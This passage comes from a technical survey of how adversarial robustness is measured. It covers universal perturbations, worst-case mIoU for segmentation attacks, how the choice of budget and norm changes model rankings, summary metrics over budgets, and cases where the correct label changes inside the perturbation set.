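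Their own knapsack certificate is also collective, but it doesn't use information about which part of the image affects which pixel. They suggest adding that information as future work.

Separate and collective figures can differ even when both are exact. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, calculated both exactly for graph networks of infinite width. Their adversary corrupts training labels instead of inputs, so it must use one set of false labels against the whole test set. On a two-class version of Cora-ML with 20 labelled nodes, an adversary who may flip 4 labels can change any single test prediction. But the 4 flips that change the most predictions still leave, on average, more than 40% unchanged for every graph network shown.

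Judging predictions collectively can also change the ranking of networks. With 2 flips, Sabanayagam and colleagues found that APPNP had the highest certified accuracy when each node was judged separately, but SGC kept the most predictions collectively. The collective curve also flattens in the middle, for reasons that are still unclear. For SGC, the second flip reduced the share of predictions kept by 25.6 percentage points, while the fifth reduced it by only 0.8.

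### One perturbation for every input

An adversary may also have to use the same change on every image in a test set. Under the usual criterion, which *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes, this universal perturbation must be small and must change the model's decision on more than a stated share of inputs. Requiring a single change suits an attacker who cannot compute a new one for each input in real time, a case that *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) describes as common in practice.

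The minimum is then at least as high as the ordinary one, because the adversary has fewer options:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\frac{1}{N}\sum_i h\big(f(X_i+\delta),Y_i\big) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_\epsilon(X_i,Y_i)$$

Suppose the linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) correctly classifies one input from each class, both with a margin of 1.2. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, separate changes to the two inputs can make both predictions wrong. A shared change that lowers the score by 1.4 takes the first margin to −0.2 but raises the second to 2.6, because the second input's correct label is −1. The shared minimum is therefore 1 correct prediction out of 2. A larger budget would not lower this minimum, because no universal perturbation can push a linear classifier's accuracy below 50% if it gets every input right and its two classes are equally common.

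A certificate that covers perturbations chosen separately for each input also covers a universal perturbation, which is the same for every input. Accuracy under a universal attack is an upper bound on ordinary robust accuracy, though often a weak one. Guarantees against universal perturbations alone are easier to obtain. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* reports a certified accuracy of 35.62% for its training method, compared with 1.51% for earlier methods aimed at the same adversary. Neither figure is a lower bound on ordinary robust accuracy.

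Training a model against universal perturbations, which apply the same change to many inputs, can make attacks on it easier to notice. In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018), the perturbations generated for the defended ImageNet and Cityscapes models were clearly visible.

### When it matters which error the model makes

Researchers usually calculate mean intersection over union (mIoU) by first adding up the pixel counts for each class across all images in the test set. Each image is perturbed separately, but because the counts are pooled, the worst perturbation for one image can depend on the other images.

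Suppose image 1 has 100 person pixels and 4 bicycle pixels, and the model labels them all correctly. Perturbation P makes the model label 20 of the person pixels as road, and perturbation Q makes it label 2 of the bicycle pixels as road. Image 2 has 396 bicycle pixels, all of which stay correctly labelled. The metric is the average IoU over person and bicycle only.

| Test set | Average IoU under P | Average IoU under Q |
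|---|---|---|
| Image 1 alone | (0.80 + 1) / 2 = 0.90 | (1 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.75 |
| Images 1 and 2 | (0.80 + 1) / 2 = 0.90 | (1 + 0.995) / 2 = 0.9975 |

Q is the worse perturbation for image 1 because it makes the model misclassify half of the image's bicycle pixels. In the larger test set, those two pixels are only 0.5% of the bicycle pixels, and P is worse. An evaluator who kept the worst result for each image would choose Q and report a nearly perfect 0.9975.

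Knowing the class totals would solve this example, but false alarms also make the most damaging attack on one image depend on the attacks on others. Suppose image 1 has 100 person pixels and a lot of road, while image 2 contains all 100 bicycle pixels in the test set. On image 1, the adversary can relabel either 100 road pixels as bicycle or 20 person pixels as road. If image 2 is intact, the false bicycle pixels do more damage (a mean IoU of 0.75 against 0.90). If the adversary has already removed every bicycle pixel in image 2, the bicycle IoU is 0 and false alarms cannot lower it further, so attacking the person pixels does more damage (0.40 against 0.50).

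One option is to calculate the mIoU of each image and average the results, so that the worst case can be found for each image separately. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) plots the distribution of these per-image values. Their average, however, is a different metric from the mIoU over all pixels. Suppose a test set has two images, one with a single bicycle pixel that stays correct and another with 99 that the adversary can cause the model to misclassify. The average per-image IoU for bicycles is then 0.50, but the IoU over all pixels is 0.01.

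### Combining attacks into a worst-case mIoU

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, deal with the problem in two steps. They first derive an upper bound on mIoU that an attack can lower one image at a time. Leaving false alarms out of the denominator can only raise a class's IoU, so for K classes

$$\text{mIoU} \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac{TP_s}{N_s}$$

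where TP_s is the number of correct pixels of class s and N_s is the number of pixels that truly belong to it. Each correct pixel now has a fixed weight, which is larger for rare classes. One attack in their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) uses these weights, with class sizes taken from the training set. The other two aim at pixel accuracy, with surrogate losses that give little or no weight to pixels already lost. Each attack runs for 300 steps, starting with twice the permitted budget and shrinking it to the real one.

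The second step combines the three results. For pixel accuracy, SEA takes the worst result for each image. For mIoU, three attacks on 1,000 images would allow 3¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, so SEA uses a greedy search:

1. Find the attack that gives the lowest mIoU over the whole test set, and use its result for every image.
2. Go through the images in random order. Switch an image to another attack's result if that lowers the mIoU of the test set.
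3. Repeat step 2 until a full round brings no improvement, which usually takes 5 to 10 rounds.

The search uses only the pixel counts for each image and attack, so it adds almost no computing time. It may stop before it finds the most damaging combination, but its result is still an upper bound on worst-case performance because every combination it tries is a possible attack.

These are the results for a robust network on Pascal VOC at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Without an attack, its pixel accuracy is 92.7% and its mIoU is between 75% and 76%.

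| Attack | Pixel accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 77.8% | 47.3% |
| SegPGD | 74.2% | 41.4% |
| SEA, Jensen–Shannon loss | 73.9% | 41.3% |
| SEA, masked cross-entropy | 74.0% | 40.6% |
| SEA, masked cross-entropy weighted by class | 77.4% | 38.4% |
| SEA, all three combined | 71.7% | 34.6% |

Of SEA's three attacks, the class-weighted one is the weakest against pixel accuracy but the strongest against mIoU. Combining the attacks lowered mIoU by another 3.8 points. At 12/255 the differences between methods were much larger, with an mIoU of 26.4% under CosPGD, 15.8% under SegPGD and 5.5% under SEA. At 4/255, SegPGD lowered mIoU slightly further than SEA did (to 64.8% against 64.9%), so an evaluator should keep the lower figure.

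Other networks had almost no robustness. SEA at only 2/255 reduced DDC-AT, a published defence for segmentation, to a pixel accuracy of 0.2% and an mIoU of 0.1%. In Croce and colleagues' comparison, 300 steps of SegPGD also reduced its pixel accuracy to 3.9%, so a thorough run of the older attack would have revealed this weakness too, although they write that the defence still appeared robust to SegPGD at this budget. They could not retest another defence, which had a reported mIoU of 17.0% at 8/255 after 100 steps of SegPGD, because its designers had not released the model.

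Unlike AutoAttack, SEA has no component that works without gradients, so it may overestimate the robustness of a defence that hides them.

Later comparisons show how easily a single attack can overstate robustness. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports an mIoU of 43.73% for the robust network in the table, at the same budget, after ten steps of an improved CosPGD, which is about nine points above SEA's result. For a similar version of SegPGD, it lists an mIoU of 79.47%, above the network's clean value of 75.20%, and an accuracy of 48.60%. The SegPGD mIoU and accuracy values were probably swapped.

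*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) again reports mIoU separately for each attack. Its attack brings mIoU on Pascal VOC below 3% by the tenth step, so combining attacks could lower it only slightly further. On a more robust network, where different attacks succeed on different images, the lowest mIoU from any single attack could still overestimate worst-case performance by several points.

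## Evidence on the choice of budget

Most of the CIFAR-10 results so far use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Results at this budget can represent a model's robustness only if other budgets would lead to similar conclusions and the correct answer is the same at every point of the ball around each input.

### Rankings at different budgets

In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues published robustness curves for 20 defences on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, in ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with 1,000 test images for each combination of model and norm. They used minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that causes an error rather than the worst result within a fixed budget. An image misclassified at distance 0.3 counts as a failure at every budget from 0.3 upwards, so a single run gives the whole curve. Each distance found is an upper bound on the image's robustness radius, so the curve is an upper bound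 on the true one.

Scionis and colleagues started with seven attacks and used a greedy algorithm to build ensembles for each norm. At every step, the algorithm gave more computation to the attack that improved the result most per extra query (a forward or backward pass through the network). They chose ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries using 17 of the defences and tested them on the other 13.

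They also ran AutoAttack at ten budgets to see whether rankings depend on the budget. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two.

Some of these changes mean little. At 4/255, the standard ImageNet budget, four of the ten networks had accuracies between 51.3% and 53.9%, and one percentage point is only ten images. Other changes are too large to dismiss. The next table shows four CIFAR-10 defences under ℓ2, with the study's own labels. The last column comes from the Defense Optimality Index, which ranks models without choosing a budget. For each image, the index takes the largest distance that any model achieved. Together, these distances describe a hypothetical defence that matches the best real one on every image. A model's score is the area under its curve as a percentage of the area under the hypothetical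 defence's curve.

| Defence | Norm used in training | Robust accuracy at 0.5 (rank) | Index (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | ℓ2 | 77.1% (1) | 82.0 (1) |
| C19 | ℓ∞ | 70.3% (5) | 59.5 (8) |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 62.2% (14) | 73.9 (3) |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 58.9% (15) | 60.4 (7) |

C8 ranks 14th at the standard budget but third over the whole curve. C19 leads C9 by more than 11 points at a budget of 0.5, but their curves cross at a larger budget, and C9 leads from there. In ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of curves cross beyond the standard budget. This suggests that most changes in ranking in ℓ∞ happen at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy matters more.

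Changing the norm can matter even more than changing the budget. C6, trained for ℓ∞, has the highest index in that norm and a robust accuracy of 66.7% at 8/255, but only 7.8% at the standard ℓ1 budget of 12. C16, trained for ℓ0, ranks first in ℓ0 and 18th in each of the other norms. The ImageNet results are more consistent, with the same five networks in the top half under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2.

### Where AutoAttack stays ahead

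The evidence on rankings would be weaker if the new ensembles were poor attacks, so Scionis and colleagues compared them with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out defences. These are the results with 12,000 queries.

| Norm | Ensemble at least as strong over the whole curve | At least as strong at the standard budget | Mean robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
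| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

(A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. AutoAttack has no ℓ0 version to compare with.)

The largest gain was on an ImageNet network under ℓ2, where the ensemble lowered the upper bound from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under ℓ∞ at the standard budget, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on eight of the 13 defences. It also used fewer queries, between 192 and 6,691 depending on the model. AutoAttack therefore remains the better choice when only the usual ℓ∞ figure is needed, while the ensembles are better for ℓ2 or a full curve.

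The comparison over whole curves may favor the ensembles. AutoAttack gives one point per run, so Scionis and colleagues connected its ten points with straight lines. Wherever the true curve falls below these lines, the comparison understates AutoAttack's strength.

They acknowledge that the index depends on which attacks and defences are in the pool, and that building the ensembles requires running every attack on the reference models first. They also note that all the attacks use gradients, so the results are unreliable for defences that hide their gradients. AutoAttack, by contrast, includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, for such cases.

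Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save computation. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, an evaluator can reject the new defence, because more queries can only lower its curve further. The new defence would rank lower under the full ensemble, but its true worst-case performance could still be higher, since the established defence's curve is also only an upper bound.

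### Summaries over all budgets

A fixed budget can hide large differences between models. In *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) describe two models that both score 0% at some budget, although one withstands every change just short of that budget and the other withstands none. The models' average minimum distances differ greatly, so Siedel and colleagues prefer that measure.

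A model's average distance equals the area under its robustness curve, as the earlier example with five images showed. The Defense Optimality Index divides this average by a number that is the same for every model. The area it uses includes each model's whole curve, because the imaginary defence's curve is the last to reach zero. Adding a better defence to the pool would lower all the scores but leave the existing models in the same order.

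The average radius can be high even when most images have a small radius. Suppose one model has a radius of 0.01 on 99 of 100 images and a radius of 5 on the last, while a second model has a radius of 0.05 on every image. The first model has the higher average, about 0.06, but an adversary with a budget of 0.02 can make the first model fail on 99 images and the second on none.

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* measures the area under the accuracy curve only up to the budget at which accuracy falls below a chosen threshold for a usable system. In one experiment with a threshold of 70%, a CIFAR network trained for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 scored higher than networks trained for larger budgets. The larger-budget networks had gained accuracy mainly where it was already below 70%, and had lost some where it was above.

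Like the budget, the threshold can determine how models rank. Suppose model A classifies 90% of images correctly up to a budget of 0.04 and none beyond it, while model B classifies 50% correctly up to 0.10 and none beyond that.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 0.03 | 90% | 50% | A |
| Robust accuracy at 0.05 | 0% | 50% | B |
| Average minimum distance | 0.036 | 0.050 | B |
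| Expected viable performance, threshold 60% | 0.036 | 0 | A |
| Expected viable performance, threshold 40% | 0.036 | 0.050 | B |

The suggested default threshold for ten classes is 25%, which comes from a formula based on random guessing, not from the needs of any application.

Adversarial hypervolume measures a model's confidence instead of its accuracy. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, measure confidence as the probability of the correct class minus the largest other probability, and count negative values as zero. They find the lowest confidence at several budgets and approximate the area under the resulting curve. They aim to detect small improvements from weak defences, such as JPEG compression, that leave accuracy near zero at the usual budget.

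But confidence can change without any change in robustness. In the earlier example, multiplying logits of 2, 1 and −1 by 1,000 raises the gap between the two largest probabilities from about 0.45 to almost exactly 1 but changes no decision. A network's hypervolume could therefore increase even if the network classifies no more altered images correctly.

Siedel and colleagues found that the PGD versions in a popular software toolbox keep running after they cause an error and use up the whole budget, so the distances they return are too large. Their algorithm takes small steps and stops as soon as the label changes. Expected viable performance takes much more computation than one robust accuracy because it needs a separate evaluation at each of many budgets.

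All of these summaries still depend partly on the choice of budget. An ordinary area weights every budget equally, even if nobody knows whether large attacks are as likely as small ones. The general formula for expected viable performance allows other weights by assigning a probability to each perturbation size. If a safety requirement sets a single limit, that limit gets all the weight, and the formula gives the performance there, or zero if that performance is below the threshold.

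A fixed ε is best justified when the application sets the budget. An engineer who has to show that a system withstands changes of up to 2/255 needs the worst case at 2/255, which an average over budgets cannot provide. Results at a shared budget are also easy to compare, as Siedel and colleagues acknowledge. But a conventional budget that matches no requirement is less suitable as a measure of robustness in general, because the full curve of worst-case performance against ε is more informative than any single number.

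### When the correct answer changes inside the ball

The definition of h_ε keeps the correct answer Y fixed throughout the ball. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes this "corrupted instance" definition from two others. Under the prediction-change definition, an attack succeeds if the model's output changes at all. Under the error-region definition, it succeeds if the model is wrong about the altered input itself.

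All three agree if the model is right on the original input and the correct answer is the same across the ball; otherwise, they can disagree. Suppose an input is a number whose correct label is "positive" if it is above 0 and "negative" otherwise. If the original input is 0.2 and the budget is 0.3, the adversary can reach −0.1.

| Definition | The altered input's prediction has to match | Perfect classifier | Classifier that always answers "positive" |
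|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted instance (used for h_ε) | the original's correct label | fails | passes |
| Prediction change | the original's prediction | fails | passes |
| Error region | the altered input's own correct label | passes | fails |

A budget this large can change an input's correct answer, and the usual definition then counts a perfect classifier's correct output as an error. The error-region definition avoids this, but the evaluator needs the correct answer for every altered input, which for images means asking people.

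Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes to handwritten digits from MNIST that make people see a different digit. Their automated attack slightly rotates and shifts training images of other digits, then uses the one closest to the original as a guide. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. They also made some of the altered images by hand. A change counted as successful if more than 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a new digit.

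| ℓ∞ budget | Automated attack | Images made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

An automated ℓ0 attack succeeded on 55% of images. On unchanged images, the share of new labels was 0%.

A classifier that always agreed with these people would score badly on the usual measure. At a budget of 0.4, it would give a new label to 88% of the digits altered by hand, so its robust accuracy on those digits could be at most 12%. Yet one certified defence guaranteed the original label for 87% of test images at that budget. This model agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by the automated attack and 12% of those altered by hand. The certificate was correct, but for some altered images it guaranteed that the model would keep giving a wrong answer. The exact robust accuracy of 51.02% that Tjeng and colleagues computed for a digit classifier at 0.4 has the same problem,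 because it also treats the original label as correct for every altered image within the budget.

A better distance would solve this if it placed every image with the same label closer to the original than any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself, because it would make it possible to classify an image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

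Budgets on MNIST are unusually large, so these percentages do not apply to photographs. In an ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an ℓ2 change of 19, more than six times the standard budget of 3.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained the network that leads the RobustBench list, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. In a small study of the 2,629 altered images that fooled it, they judged 727 to be invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. They estimate that people would classify about 90% of the whole attacked test set correctly, which assumes that people would get all 7,371 other images right.

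Leaving out the 727 invalid images would raise the network's accuracy to 7,371 of 9,273, or 79.5%. This is not a corrected robust accuracy, because the ball around the original photograph may also contain an image that still fits its label and fools the network. At most, the result shows that part of the gap between 73.71% and 100% comes from the test rather than the network.

The human figure is not a worst case for people either, because the attack searched for images that fool a network. A search aimed at people might find more damaging changes. Bartoldson and colleagues cite related findings on larger photographs. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that images made with ordinary networks fooled people only when shown briefly. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that small ℓ2 changes can mislead people, more so when the attacked network was trained to be robust. The share of invalid images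 may therefore rise as networks improve, so a test that was fair to an older network could be less fair to a newer one.

Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from the training of many networks and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation. This prediction is close to their human estimate, but both numbers are rough. Even if 90% is the highest accuracy achievable in practice, the best network is about 16 points below it, so the label problem does not make the benchmark useless yet.

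### Cutting the ball short

In *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020) propose shrinking the set of allowed changes where the balls around data points overlap. In their example, a point at (1, 1) belongs to class A and one at (2, 1) to class B. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, the adversary can turn either point into the other, so no classifier can label both correctly and be robust at both.

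Their adversary must stay within the budget and inside the original's Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to the original than to any other data point. An adversary who starts at (1, 1) therefore cannot reach the line halfway to (2, 1), and the conflict disappears. If the budget is less than half the smallest distance between two data points, the Voronoi condition changes nothing.

As the budget grows without limit, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest data point, is the only classifier that is right throughout every cell, apart from the boundaries between cells. At large budgets, the measure therefore tests whether a model agrees with that classifier. This is a questionable goal for images, since the nearest photograph in pixel distance may show something else.

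The Voronoi rule also resolves only conflicts between recorded data points. An altered 3 can look like a 5 and still be closer to the original 3 than to any other image in the dataset. The rule would still label this image a 3, so it would not have prevented the problem that Tramèr and colleagues found.

### The same budget on altered data

The effect of a budget also depends on how the data are recorded. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) changed the contrast of CIFAR-10 images and smoothed MNIST digits while keeping the content recognizable. They trained new networks on each version and tested them on the same version with PGD.

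| Data | Budget (ℓ∞) | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, robust training | Accuracy under PGD, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, lower contrast | 8/255 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 8/255 | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, higher contrast | 8/255 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| MNIST, black and white only | 0.3 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 0.3 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
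| MNIST, strongly smoothed | 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |

Across versions of CIFAR-10 with different contrast, clean accuracy barely changed, but accuracy under attack ranged from 33.0% to 78.1%. In the higher-contrast version, brightness values of 0.4 and 0.6 become about 0.17 and 0.83, so the difference between them grows from 0.2 to 0.67, while the adversary can still change each value by at most 8/255.

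That explanation is incomplete. When Ding and colleagues rescaled black-and-white digits so that the classes were as close as in the smoothed digits, accuracy under attack stayed near 98.6%, compared with about 90% for the smoothed digits. They also tested whether brighter and darker pixel values protect an image because the adversary cannot move them below 0 or above 1. Removing those limits changed the CIFAR-10 results by at most 0.3 points.

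They also give a mathematical example in which every classifier is perfect on clean data. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a cube with d dimensions. In the first version, the label depends on whether the first coordinate is above 1/2. Only inputs within ε of that boundary are vulnerable in ℓ∞, a share of 2ε. In the second version, the label depends on whether the sum of all coordinates is above d/2, and the robust error of a perfect classifier is at least

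$$1 - \frac{1}{4d\epsilon^2}$$

For 3,072 coordinates and a budget of 8/255, the robust error is 6.3% in the first version and at least 91.7% in the second. Under the error-region definition, neither classifier makes any errors, because the correct label changes at the boundary. The example shows both weaknesses of a fixed budget: the same ε can give very different robust errors on two datasets, and the worst case may count correct answers as errors.

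Ding and colleagues found that changes in exposure also affect robust accuracy, so a different camera setting could change the result. Robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 on one set of photographs does not reliably predict robust accuracy at that budget on another.

### Allowed changes that are not a ball

Nothing in the definition requires a norm. Buzhinsky and colleagues write A(X) for the set of allowed versions of an input, with the ε-ball as one common choice. The worst-case performance is then

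$$h_A(X,Y) = \min_{\tilde X \in A(X)} h(f(\tilde X), Y)$$

As with balls, a larger set never raises the minimum, and clean performance is an upper bound if A(X) includes the original.

Buzhinsky and colleagues use this freedom to search for more natural changes. They use a generative model, which turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Small changes to the code alter the image's content rather than its individual pixels. They tested five classifiers on each of three image tasks and found that robustness to these changes was associated with clean accuracy, but found no association with conventional robustness in an ℓp ball. A model that is more robust than others under one set of allowed changes may therefore not be more robust under another.

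For a graph, A(X) can contain every graph that differs from the original by at most r added or deleted links. The Citeseer graph has 2,110 nodes and therefore 2,224,995 possible links. With r = 1, an evaluator could in principle test every altered graph. With r = 2, there are about 2.5 trillion altered graphs, so the evaluator has to use attacks or certificates instead.

For text, the set can contain versions of a sentence with some words replaced by synonyms. A ten-word sentence with five synonyms for each word has 1,176 versions with at most two substitutions (including the original) and about 60 million with any number. A computer can check all 1,176 and find the exact minimum. The assumption that the correct answer stays the same depends on the synonym list. If the list allows "cheap" to replace "inexpensive", a positive review may become less positive, and the evaluator has to decide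 whether the original label still applies.

There is no natural measure of distance between prompts for a language model, so an evaluator might write several versions of each question. For example, a model might answer four questions, each in three wordings.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | right | right | right | wrong | 75% |
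| Wording 2 | right | right | wrong | right | 75% |
| Wording 3 | right | wrong | right | right | 75% |
| Worst wording for each question | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 25% |

Worst-case accuracy is 75% if the same wording style must be used for every question, as with a universal perturbation, and 25% if the wording can vary by question. Anyone reporting "worst-prompt" accuracy therefore has to specify which they mean.

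The 25% is exact for these three wordings, but only an upper bound for all the ways a person might ask the same questions. A fourth wording that makes the model miss question 1 would lower it to 0%.
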